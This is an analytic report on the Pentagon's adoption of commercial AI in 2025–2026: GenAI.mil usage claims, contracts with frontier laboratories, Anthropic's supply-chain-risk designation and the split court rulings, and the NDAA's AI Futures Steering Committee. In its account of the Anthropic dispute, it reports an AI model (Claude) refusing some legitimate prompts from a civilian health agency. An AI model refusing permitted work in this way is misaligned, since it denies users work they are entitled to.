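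Eight weeks is still much faster than the two years Stanley described. Deploying models on classified networks is harder. In May the Department made deals with technology companies to do this, but Obis (2026), in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, found it unclear when the models would be available. Hegseth had promised the leading models at all classification levels, but the versions of ChatGPT and Grok added to GenAI.mil in August handle only unclassified information, which can be sensitive.

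### Who uses GenAI.mil, and for what

Michael said on June 12 that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 AI users in December, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Two weeks later the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office reported that just over 1.6 million people "have used" GenAI.mil since its launch. Both figures can be right only if nearly everyone who had tried the platform used it every day.

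The number of prompts makes that very unlikely. CDO Magazine (2026) cites a post from Michael's own office, reported in May, that counted 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts. That is about 44 prompts per user since December, or roughly half a million per working day across the Department. Use was growing, which narrows the gap a little, but Michael most likely gave a cumulative total as a daily one.

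The total then barely moved over the summer. Edwards reported 1.7 million users in early July, and on August 31 the Department was still reporting just over 1.7 million unique users, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. In late September the Pentagon's top AI officer claimed more than 2 million users in a single week, according to Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). ChatGPT and Grok had joined the platform about three weeks earlier and may have attracted many new users, but a change in how users were counted would explain the increase equally well. All of these figures come from the Department, and no outside auditor seems to have checked them.

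The counts matter because Hegseth wanted usage and mission impact to determine which AI tools keep their funding. Gavin Kliger, the Department's chief data officer, told Nextgov/FCW in April that the growth had been "organic". That is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's message in December, and logins are weak evidence that a tool works if people log in because the secretary expects it.

In most of the reported successes, people did existing tasks faster. According to Nextgov/FCW, a laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency cut the time to draft a statement of work "from weeks to hours", and someone at Navy Recruiting Command built a personnel database in three months instead of several years. An agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division shortened a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, and another cut a reporting process for the soccer World Cup from about 20 minutes to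 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. These gains are large if the Department's estimates are right.

Redesign takes longer than that, so its absence from a list of early successes is weak evidence against the strategy. Remarks by the people in charge are stronger evidence. In October Andrew Mapes, CDAO's principal deputy, said that users' jobs were already hard enough and that his office was "not trying to layer on top of that", MeriTalk reported. He wanted tools that fit easily into users' existing workflows. This was a sensible way to get busy people to use software, but Hegseth had written in January that becoming "AI-first" would take more.

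## Frontier laboratories as Pentagon suppliers

Hegseth's plan to give the newest models to the whole Department made the Department depend on a few companies, some of which had only recently agreed to do military work. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's published rules still banned "military and warfare" uses. By May 2026, the Pentagon had agreements to run AI from eight companies on its classified networks. It was also removing the products of a ninth, Anthropic, which had refused to drop two limits on military use of its models.

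### From bans to contracts

OpenAI deleted the words "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses in January 2024, though it kept a ban on developing weapons. That December it agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defenses against drones. Google had promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after its employees protested a Pentagon project to analyze drone video. It dropped the promise from its AI principles in February 2025.

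Anthropic relaxed its rules in stages. In June 2024 it began letting selected government agencies use its model Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, but still banned its use for weapons and malicious cyber operations. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security users, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", roughly meaning weapons that choose and attack people without human control.

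The Pentagon announced an award to OpenAI on June 16, 2025. Four weeks later, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, apparently counting the June award as one of the four. In February 2026, xAI and OpenAI reached separate deals for classified systems five days apart, according to a July letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Hegseth (Warren, 2026).

The largest group of agreements followed on May 1. The Pentagon named seven companies that morning and added Oracle later in the day, Breaking Defense reported. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes all eight as leading "frontier" AI companies, a label that only loosely fits some of them. Nvidia mainly sells chips, and Oracle and Amazon Web Services mainly rent out computing power. Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs, had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote her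 letter.

### What the Pentagon buys

| | July 2025 awards | May 2026 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle |
| Stated purpose | Develop "agentic AI workflows" for a variety of missions | Combine data, improve understanding of a situation and help personnel make decisions |
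| Networks | Not specified | Impact Level 6, for information up to Secret, and Impact Level 7, for more sensitive classified systems |
| Published value | Up to $200 million for each company | None |
| Use terms in the announcement | None | "Lawful operational use" |

The June 2025 award to OpenAI was an "other transaction" for a prototype, a type of agreement that Congress exempted from most procurement rules to attract companies that don't usually sell to the military. If the prototype works, the Department can often give the company a production contract without a new competition. The other three awards seem to have taken the same form. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) described all four as two-year contracts, although the Pentagon's notice for OpenAI gave an estimated completion date of July 2026.

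When the Pentagon signed with OpenAI, it committed just under $2 million, about 1 percent of the $200 million ceiling, so the ceiling is a poor measure of how much officials expected from the technology.

CDAO wanted the companies' engineers as well as their models. In an agentic workflow, for example, a unit might report a broken engine, and an agent would check the stock of parts, draft an order and send it to an officer for approval. The agent could use a model the company already sells, but much of the work is connecting it to military databases and testing the result.

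The California court's order contains the most detailed public account of who controls a model after delivery, at least in Anthropic's case. Once the company gives the trained model to the Department or a main contractor, it can't see what users type, change the model or shut it down. The model doesn't change by itself, so an update means replacing it with a newly trained one. Anthropic decides what to train and offer, but the Department and its cloud providers test and approve each new model before the Department decides whether to install it.

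A supplier can limit how its model is used through contract terms or through training. Users can break contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms on military systems. A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests, but the model may then refuse an officer who is following every rule. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

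Other suppliers may have kept more control, or less. Warren complained that the Department had disclosed almost nothing about the May agreements except that they permit lawful use. She asked for the full text of all eight contracts.

### The two limits

In the fall of 2025 the Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Department told the company to accept "all lawful uses", a condition Hegseth extended to every AI contract in January. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4 to March 4.

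Anthropic had different reasons for the two limits. It considered Claude too unreliable to control lethal weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. This judgment concerned the models of early 2026 and might not apply to a better model.

The argument about surveillance gets stronger as models improve. Amodei wrote that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Agencies can already buy large commercial datasets that include personal data on Americans, but they have never had enough analysts to study everyone in them. Software that could do so might produce a record of most people's movements without breaking any law, which would be a transformative capability even without AGI.

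The Department mainly argued that the government decides how to use lawful force and that a supplier must not be able to veto its decisions. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that the Department had many other vendors who had never raised them. Two days later, Amodei publicly agreed that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He had also offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier.

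Michael set out the case for treating Anthropic as a security risk in a four-page memo on March 2. He wrote that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain", that it had become hostile in the press, and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active operations. He later explained the first point by describing a meeting on December 4, where he said Anthropic's leaders had stated that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If his account is accurate, the objection was reasonable, because a commander would not want to have to call a supplier during a missile attack.

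Michael's complaint about active operations was weaker. It rested on a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor, and Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation. Before the Department acted against Anthropic, Amodei had told it that the company did not object to that use.

The Department's acceptance of OpenAI is harder to explain. In July OpenAI said that its Pentagon contracts bar mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits sound at least as strict as Anthropic's. The contracts may only restate existing law and Pentagon policy, or they may let the Department judge whether a use is allowed. In an internal memo that later became public, Amodei dismissed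 the "safety layer" in OpenAI's February deal as "safety theater", but Anthropic was a competitor that had just lost the business. No one could resolve the question without reading the contracts. Warren also asked whether the Department had offered other companies terms that it refused Anthropic.

### The Pentagon's measures

At the February meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses, or he would designate it a supply chain risk. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that the product is dangerous, while using the Act implies that it is essential.

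At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". On March 3 he signed formal designations under two laws, and on March 5 the Department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products. The Treasury, the State Department and other civilian agencies had already begun to drop Claude.

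The Department also canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But Michael was still negotiating on March 4, when he wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here." After the talks collapsed, the Pentagon kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

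### Opposite rulings from two courts

Anthropic filed two suits on March 9, one against each designation. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation on March 26 and struck it down on August 27. The law behind that designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. By the August ruling, the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with deployed models, and it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Lin ruled that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. She also wrote that the Department was free to choose any AI supplier.

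Lin's ruling removed the ban on Anthropic's business with military contractors and the order to all federal agencies, but it did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. She gave considerable weight to officials' actions before the dispute became public. The Department had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the same two limits were in force.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined on April 8 to suspend the second designation, citing the active military conflict, and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. The law in this case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers risks from "any person". The majority held that it requires no hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. They thought it enough that the way Anthropic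 trained Claude might limit military operations, even if the company had no access to the model after delivery.

The majority relied partly on the refusals at the health agency and on Anthropic's reported objection to a potential operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority also noted that Anthropic could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the law as requiring malicious intent.

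The different wording of the two laws explains much of the split, but the courts also disagreed about motive. Lin thought the government was making an example of a critic, while the Washington majority thought the government was reacting to a company that had refused a contract term. The July 2025 agreement and later negotiations support parts of both readings. A customer can reasonably leave a supplier over a contract term, but it does not need to forbid others from dealing with that supplier.

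The Washington decision could affect every laboratory that sells to the Pentagon, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government could use the law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. OpenAI's published limits might protect it only as long as the Department accepts them.

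### The position in December 2026

The California injunction and the Washington designation both remain in force, so the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts but cannot impose the wider ban. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The administration opposed the request on November 18, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely, noting in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

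In September the Department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Asked on November 20 whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, Michael replied, "Not for sort of war activities", which does not rule out other uses. He also complained that Anthropic's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development. Those prohibitions go beyond the two limits in the court record, and he may have been referring to the company's standard commercial terms.

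Other parts of the government still want Anthropic's products. The company now offers Claude Mythos 5.2, a cybersecurity model, to vetted security teams in the US public sector through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Some participants in an earlier pilot reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months. Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many have been repaired.

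### What the companies were predicting about AGI

Neither CDAO's July 2025 notice nor the May 2026 release mentions AGI. The notice comes closest with "the most advanced AI models", which ranks existing products. The Department has not published the contracts, which could contain terms on future systems.

The suppliers were much less reserved about AGI. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI". In March Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. In April Google DeepMind researchers wrote that they found it plausible that such systems would exist by 2030. In a January 2026 essay, published during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years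 away, though it could also take much longer.

Anthropic's two-year agreement with the Pentagon was due to run until July 2027, and the company had forecast that powerful AI would arrive within that term. A customer who believed the forecast would want to settle certain questions in advance, such as whether it would get the new system before other buyers. CDAO's notice, however, concerns workflows and access to current models.

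Officials had reason to discount these forecasts because the companies making them were also raising money and looking for customers. The forecasts still became part of the argument over the supply chain. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank aligned with Trump urged the D.C. Circuit in November not to rehear the case and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats from frontier models. A laboratory that warns about its technology may give the government grounds to exclude it as a supplier.

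### Whether the contracts changed official expectations

Official language about AI changed considerably between 2023 and 2026. In November 2023 Hicks considered most commercial language models too immature to meet the Pentagon's principles. By July 2025 CDAO wanted agents for warfighting, intelligence and office work, and Doug Matty, then its head, said that AI "is transforming the Department's ability to support our warfighters". According to ExecutiveGov, Matty's successor, Cameron Stanley, spoke in November 2026 of harnessing "the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence". Trump had by then ordered agencies to use that term, so Stanley's use of it is weak evidence of what he expected.

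The tasks changed less than the language used to describe them. The May 2026 release connects the agreements to an "AI-first fighting force", but the work it describes is combining data, understanding a situation and helping people decide. The aims of the 2023 strategy were largely the same. The move to agents is the clearest increase in assumed ability, because software that carries out a series of steps has to be more reliable than software that answers a question.

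The 2025 contracts can't have caused that increase in expectations, because CDAO was already asking for agents when it announced the contracts. Its interest in the laboratories began even earlier. In December 2024, the Pentagon's report on Task Force Lima recommended that the Department be able to license frontier models. The companies may have influenced officials through earlier demonstrations and sales meetings, but the contracts were more a result of higher expectations than a cause.

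The contracts probably affected what the Department wrote about control. Its argument with Anthropic over "all lawful uses" began in the fall of 2025, before Hegseth put the condition into his January strategy. In May, after the dispute, the Department stressed a "diverse suite" of suppliers and protection against dependence on one vendor. Both changes are about securing access to models and would make sense whether AI improved quickly or slowly.

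The change of administration is one of three other possible causes of the higher expectations. It explains the tone well. Hegseth's strategy has a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", and its hostility to limits set by companies would have been surprising under Hicks. But officials under President Biden had already set up a unit to deliver frontier models, so the new administration inherited the interest in them.

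Competition with China cannot by itself explain why the change came in 2025, because Pentagon documents from 2018, 2023 and 2024 had already given it as a reason to adopt AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, which may have increased the pressure, but the release was also a sign that models everywhere were improving.

Faster progress in the models is the explanation that best fits the evidence. Agents became noticeably more useful during 2025, and CDAO asked for them that summer. The reaction to Mythos Preview in 2026 is better evidence, because Anthropic was no longer a Pentagon supplier by then. In May Michael called the model "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair software flaws, and in June Trump signed the order on testing frontier models. Evidently a model could alarm officials even if its developer had no Pentagon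 contract. Contact with the company still mattered, since Anthropic had briefed senior officials on Mythos before releasing it to anyone outside the company.

Internal drafts would help separate these causes. If CDAO staff were asking for agents in late 2024, neither the new administration nor the 2025 contracts could have started the change. If the request first appeared after Hegseth's appointees arrived, politics would be a more likely cause. Test results would be even more useful. If progress in the models drove the change, officials should have revised their plans soon after a new model did well, regardless of who was in office or which company built it.

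Comparing offices could isolate the effect of the contracts. If the contracts had an effect, staff who worked with the laboratories should have raised their expectations of AI earlier than similar staff who didn't. The January 2026 National Defense Strategy mentions AI only briefly, which hints at such a gap between the Pentagon's AI specialists and its force planners. But people who already expected a lot from AI were more likely to seek out the laboratories, so the comparison would need a record of what both groups believed before July 2025.

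## Artificial general intelligence in defense law

The Pentagon's AI strategies of 2023 and 2026 do not mention AGI, but a federal law has required the Pentagon to plan for it since December 2025. Section 1535 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 orders the secretary of defense to form the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, made up of senior officials. The committee must write a policy for AI "more advanced than any existing" system, including AGI, and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. Congress did not define AGI in the section or estimate when it might arrive.

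### How the provision became law

The idea began in the Senate under a more direct name, as an AGI steering committee in Section 1626 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the NDAA. The Armed Services Committee approved that version by 26 votes to 1 on July 9, 2025, according to its *FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary*. CDAO announced its awards to four frontier laboratories on July 14, and the House committee passed its own NDAA a day later, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). The July awards therefore can't have prompted the Senate provision, although OpenAI's first award in June could have.

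On July 31 Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), to create the same committee. AIP's *A bill to require the Secretary of Defense to establish the Artificial* (2025) lists one cosponsor, a Democrat. The Armed Services Committee had already published the full text of its NDAA, as Friedman's *Senate bill features strategy on protecting defense critical infrastructure from cyberattacks* (2025) reported on July 18. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025), a page on a bill-tracking site, lists the Senate NDAA as a companion to Rounds's bill. The bill therefore probably resembled section 1626 closely and put the proposal on record separately. Its wording is the best guide to what the Senate first intended.

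Negotiators from the two chambers then drew on section 1626 and on section 235 of the House version, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. The group, which lobbies for AI safeguards, says it helped shape both sections. The resulting provision became law on December 18, 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. It keeps the committee's membership, chairs, deadlines and end date from Rounds's bill, but changes the committee's name and duties, requires quarterly meetings and doesn't define AGI.

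| | S. 2604 (July 2025) | Section 1535 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | Yes | None |
| Policy for future systems | Not required | Evaluation, adoption, governance and risk mitigation for AI beyond any existing system, including AGI |
| Technology | The "current trajectory" of technologies that "would support" AGI | The "forecasted trajectory", over several time horizons, of technologies that "could enable" AGI |
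| Rivals | Their path "towards the goal" of AGI | Their possible uses of AI, "including any pursuit or development" of AGI |
| Military effects | Applications and implications of AGI | Effects of "advanced or general purpose" AI on networks, doctrine, training and commanders |
| Adoption strategy | For AGI, with ethical and policy guardrails | For "advanced or general purpose" AI, with technical guardrails as well and ways for people to override it |
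| Resources | Include purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | "Broad resource requirements" for funding, personnel and infrastructure |
| Defense | Strategies to counter AGI | Strategies to counter AI, including AGI |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |
| Committee formed by | April 1, 2026 | April 1, 2026 |
| Report due | January 31, 2027 | January 31, 2027 |
| End date | December 31, 2027 | December 31, 2027 |

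### Who sits on the committee

The co-chairs are the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-ranking military officer. The 11 other members required by law are the second-ranking officers of the five armed services and the National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the head of CDAO. Emil Michael is the under secretary for research, and Cameron Stanley heads CDAO. The secretary of defense may add other members.

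Together, these officials control the Department's budget, weapons programs, research and much of its training, which is most of what the Department would have to change if AGI arrived. The list omits the under secretary for policy, which is odd because that office helps approve autonomous weapons and the committee's strategy must cover human control of AI.

The first duty, setting a policy for future systems, is the most practical. If a laboratory offered the Department a model that could plan a military campaign better than any headquarters, a good policy would already specify who tests the model, which commands may use it, which decisions stay with officers, and what would make the Department withdraw it. The January 2026 strategy specifies little of this, because its 30-day rule concerns how fast a model reaches users.

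The deputy secretary must send Congress an unclassified report and publish it, though it may include a classified annex. Outsiders should therefore be able to read at least part of the Department's thinking on AGI.

### What the mandate assumes

Section 1535 is good evidence that Congress considered AGI possible, but not that it expected AGI soon. The section orders a forecast, and a senator who put the chance of AGI by 2035 at one in twenty could sensibly have voted for it, since a few meetings are a small burden compared with being unprepared.

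Rounds's bill made two assumptions that negotiators removed from the enacted text. It treated AGI as a project the Department might one day help to finance, since purchase commitments and loan guarantees are ways to help a company build something expensive or to reserve the output. It also assumed that America's rivals were pursuing AGI. Negotiators also replaced "would support" with "could enable". The enacted text is easier to defend because it would still be reasonable if AGI turned out to be far away or China were not trying to build it.

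Both texts list nearly the same technologies to study, including frontier models, software agents, world models (which predict how an environment will change), neuromorphic computing (hardware modeled on nervous systems) and cognitive science. Such a varied list suggests that the drafters were not convinced that larger language models would soon become AGI. They seem either to have been unsure which route would succeed or to have asked several experts who favored different ones.

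Congress dropped the fairly broad definition of AGI in Rounds's bill, which covered systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems built for specific tasks. A model could meet that definition before it had shown the ability, and even if it failed at many tasks. Because the final text had no definition, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used one from IBM, which requires a system to match or exceed people "across any task". The committee could report that AGI is close or decades away depending on which of these definitions it uses.

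Section 1535 defines AI using the broad definition from the NDAA for fiscal year 2019, which sets no limit on ability. Congress defined "innovation ecosystem" in the same section, so it probably left AGI undefined by choice or because it could not agree on a definition, rather than by oversight.

The standard in the first duty partly makes up for this, because a policy for AI "more advanced than any existing" system can go ahead without agreement on what counts as AGI. But Congress did not specify the date for deciding which systems count as existing. If the date is December 2025, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced four months later, probably already qualifies as more advanced. If it is whenever the committee meets, the policy never has to cover a system that anyone can test.

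### The change of name

There was a defensible reason to remove AGI from the title, though the negotiators may not have had it in mind. A committee on AI futures can study agents that run a supply network or help plan an operation even if its members believe AGI is impossible, in which case an AGI committee would have had nothing to do. With the broader name, a four-star officer also does not have to defend the term AGI at a hearing.

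The wording of the duties matters more than the title. AGI was the subject of all five duties in Rounds's bill, but the enacted law mentions it in only four of six. The two that omit it, the study of operational effects and the strategy for adoption, are the closest to military practice. Both cover "advanced or general purpose" AI, a phrase that fits the chatbots already on GenAI.mil. The committee could satisfy the adoption clause with a strategy for those chatbots, without considering how AGI would affect the armed forces. It would still have to discuss AGI in the policy and the forecasts, but could do so in general terms.

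### The reporting schedule

Congress gave the Department more than 13 months from enactment to produce one report and did not require an update. Hegseth, by comparison, wanted new models available to users within 30 days of release. A forecast written in the summer of 2026 could miss several generations of models by the time Congress reads it. Congress's timetable suits a technology that changes over years, but Congress usually asks for reports this way, so the timetable may reflect habit more than any view of AI.

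The budget calendar adds to the delay. The president's budget request for fiscal year 2028 is due in early February 2027, days after the committee's report. The report's findings could therefore hardly affect any request before the one for fiscal year 2029, which begins in October 2028. The committee will have ended nine months before that fiscal year begins, unless Congress extends it.

If AGI arrived in 2027, the required policy, if finished, would be more useful than almost anything else the Pentagon has published on AI. But quarterly meetings would be far too slow, and the law does not provide for emergency sessions or early reports, though members could call extra meetings themselves.

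### What the committee has done

Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, tried to get the committee to start work before its first deadline. On March 3, 2026, he wrote to Hegseth, suggesting six areas for it to examine and requesting a staff briefing within 60 days. The next day, Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) called the committee "nascent."

Senator Jim Banks's questions are more specific than those in the law. In his letter, published in full in his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), he asked for the Pentagon's current estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models. He also asked how well it could predict, before their release, what Chinese models would do. He asked whether China could hide advanced AI in secret data centers, and whether flows of power and chips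 would reveal them. His letter also asked about "recursive improvement", in which AI becomes good enough at AI research to speed up its own development, and whether this could give one country a lasting lead.

He wrote, "We do not know if this progress will occur rapidly or slowly", and said the Department should therefore prepare for several possibilities. He gave the example of DeepSeek, which he said had caught much of the national security community off guard in 2025. Neither his office nor the Pentagon appears to have announced whether the briefing took place.

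It is also unclear whether the committee exists. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public sign by June 30 that the Department had formed it by the April deadline or held a first meeting. They noted that the law doesn't require the Department to tell Congress or the public about either. Nothing published from then to December seems to settle the question, so the committee's leaders are known only from the posts the law names. Senior officials may have been meeting privately. If so, the January report should show it.

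Stanley, one of the committee's statutory members, said on September 23 that AI was "accelerating quite rapidly" and that slowing American development would amount to unilateral disarmament, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. He gave no date for any new ability. His job is to spread AI through the Department, and several other members also buy or use it, so the committee may be better at planning adoption than at asking whether a system is too risky to adopt.

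The committee also has to compete with a White House group for Michael's time and staff. In October President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Michael as one of its three vice chairs and Hegseth as a member. It has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. That report should be due around February 2027, within weeks of the committee's. The two groups cover different subjects, since the White House group is reportedly looking at banks, farms and water supplies more than at military plans, but Michael is likely to put the president's deadline first.

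### The case for the committee

Supporters mainly argue that the Pentagon should prepare for AGI before it exists. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the committee to track progress at home and abroad and to set up the coordination needed "when these capabilities materialize". The group presents this both as a safeguard and as a way for the United States to avoid falling behind in adopting the technology. This may explain why the proposal attracted so little opposition, since it could appeal both to senators who feared AGI and to those who wanted the United States to have it first.

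Basumallik and colleagues make an argument about bureaucracy that I find more persuasive. Programs inside the Pentagon compete for money and leaders' attention, and planning for a hypothetical technology usually gets less of both than this year's problems. A deadline set by Congress gives officials a reason to put AGI on the agenda. They note that similar committees have helped the Department make progress on software modernization and autonomous systems.

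The January 2026 strategy supports their point because it left no office responsible for assessing how a much more capable model would affect forces and plans. Section 1535 assigns roughly that task to people senior enough to act on the findings.

### Distraction, or too little power?

One objection is that AGI distracts the Pentagon from the AI it already has. The published version is weakly sourced. *NDAA Bill Proposes Pentagon AI Futures Committee for AGI Preparedness*, a page on the news aggregator Improve the News, cites unnamed critics who call chasing AGI "a dangerous distraction" from America's real competitive edge. But the concern is reasonable, because CDAO's staff shortages and the slow approval of software affect troops now.

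This objection is a weak argument against section 1535, though. The law requires the committee to meet only about four times a year, and Congress gave the assessment of current models to a separate team under section 1533. Much of the committee's work would also help with current systems, since an officer needs a way to override an AI agent however capable it is. The objection would be stronger if the committee asked for large research programs or took scarce experts away from testing.

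The committee's lack of power is the more serious problem. Congress gave it no dedicated staff or money. Basumallik and colleagues warn that busy members may send subordinates with less authority, who could draft a report that satisfies Congress but postpones the hard disagreements. Depending on when it first convenes, the committee may meet only three or four times before the report is due. After that, it has 11 months left to refine and implement its policies, with no further deadlines.

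The Department's record is not encouraging, given how late it was with CDAO's charter and the 2023 strategy's implementation plan. Congress could have penalized the steering committee for missing its deadline, but section 1535 includes no such penalty. By comparison, Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate's next defense bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet prescribed objectives. Without a similar restriction, the committee's progress depends largely on whether Banks or somebody else in Congress keeps asking about it.

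### The fiscal year 2027 bills

Some members of Congress have already proposed a stronger replacement or addition. In March 2026, With Honor, a group that supports veterans in Congress, published a list of proposals, *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), that included making threats from AGI part of CDAO's responsibilities. In June, Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, offered a much more ambitious version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

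Harrigan wanted a permanent "AGI Preparedness Initiative" inside CDAO. It would define tiers of AGI, run war games and write crisis response plans that covered coordination with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters. A separate cell would track Chinese progress toward AGI. CDAO would have a year to plan how to work the findings into military contingency and campaign plans. No published Pentagon strategy goes that far in treating future AI as something that might invalidate existing war plans.

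The amendment also required CDAO to assess the value of a centralized, highly secure project, led by the Defense Department, to develop AGI. A congressional advisory commission had recommended a similar "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024, but Harrigan proposed only to study the idea. He wanted the Defense Department to examine the Energy Department's protection of nuclear secrets as a possible model for keeping dangerous AI away from adversaries.

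Harrigan's definition of AGI requires systems to match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains, including chemical and biological weapons, hacking, persuasion, research and self-improvement. A model that excelled at all of these but was bad at ordinary office work or at understanding people would probably meet this definition. It might not meet Rounds's, which counts most cognitive tasks. For a defense planner, a list of dangerous abilities is easier to test for and arguably more relevant.

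The amendment would have fixed the shortage of dedicated staff, but those staff would have lacked the authority of the deputy secretary or the vice chiefs. CDAO's experts would have had time to study AGI, and at least half of the technical staff would have needed graduate-level education or equivalent experience in AI or a related field. The office would also have had to teach every general and admiral about AI and recommend changes to export controls, which is a lot of work for an organization that had struggled to finish its own charter. The steering committee and a staff like the one Harrigan proposed would work better together than either would alone.

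The House probably did not adopt the amendment. It passed its NDAA on July 22 by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* mentions a program for reporting AI incidents but no AGI initiative, though a short news report would not cover everything in the bill.

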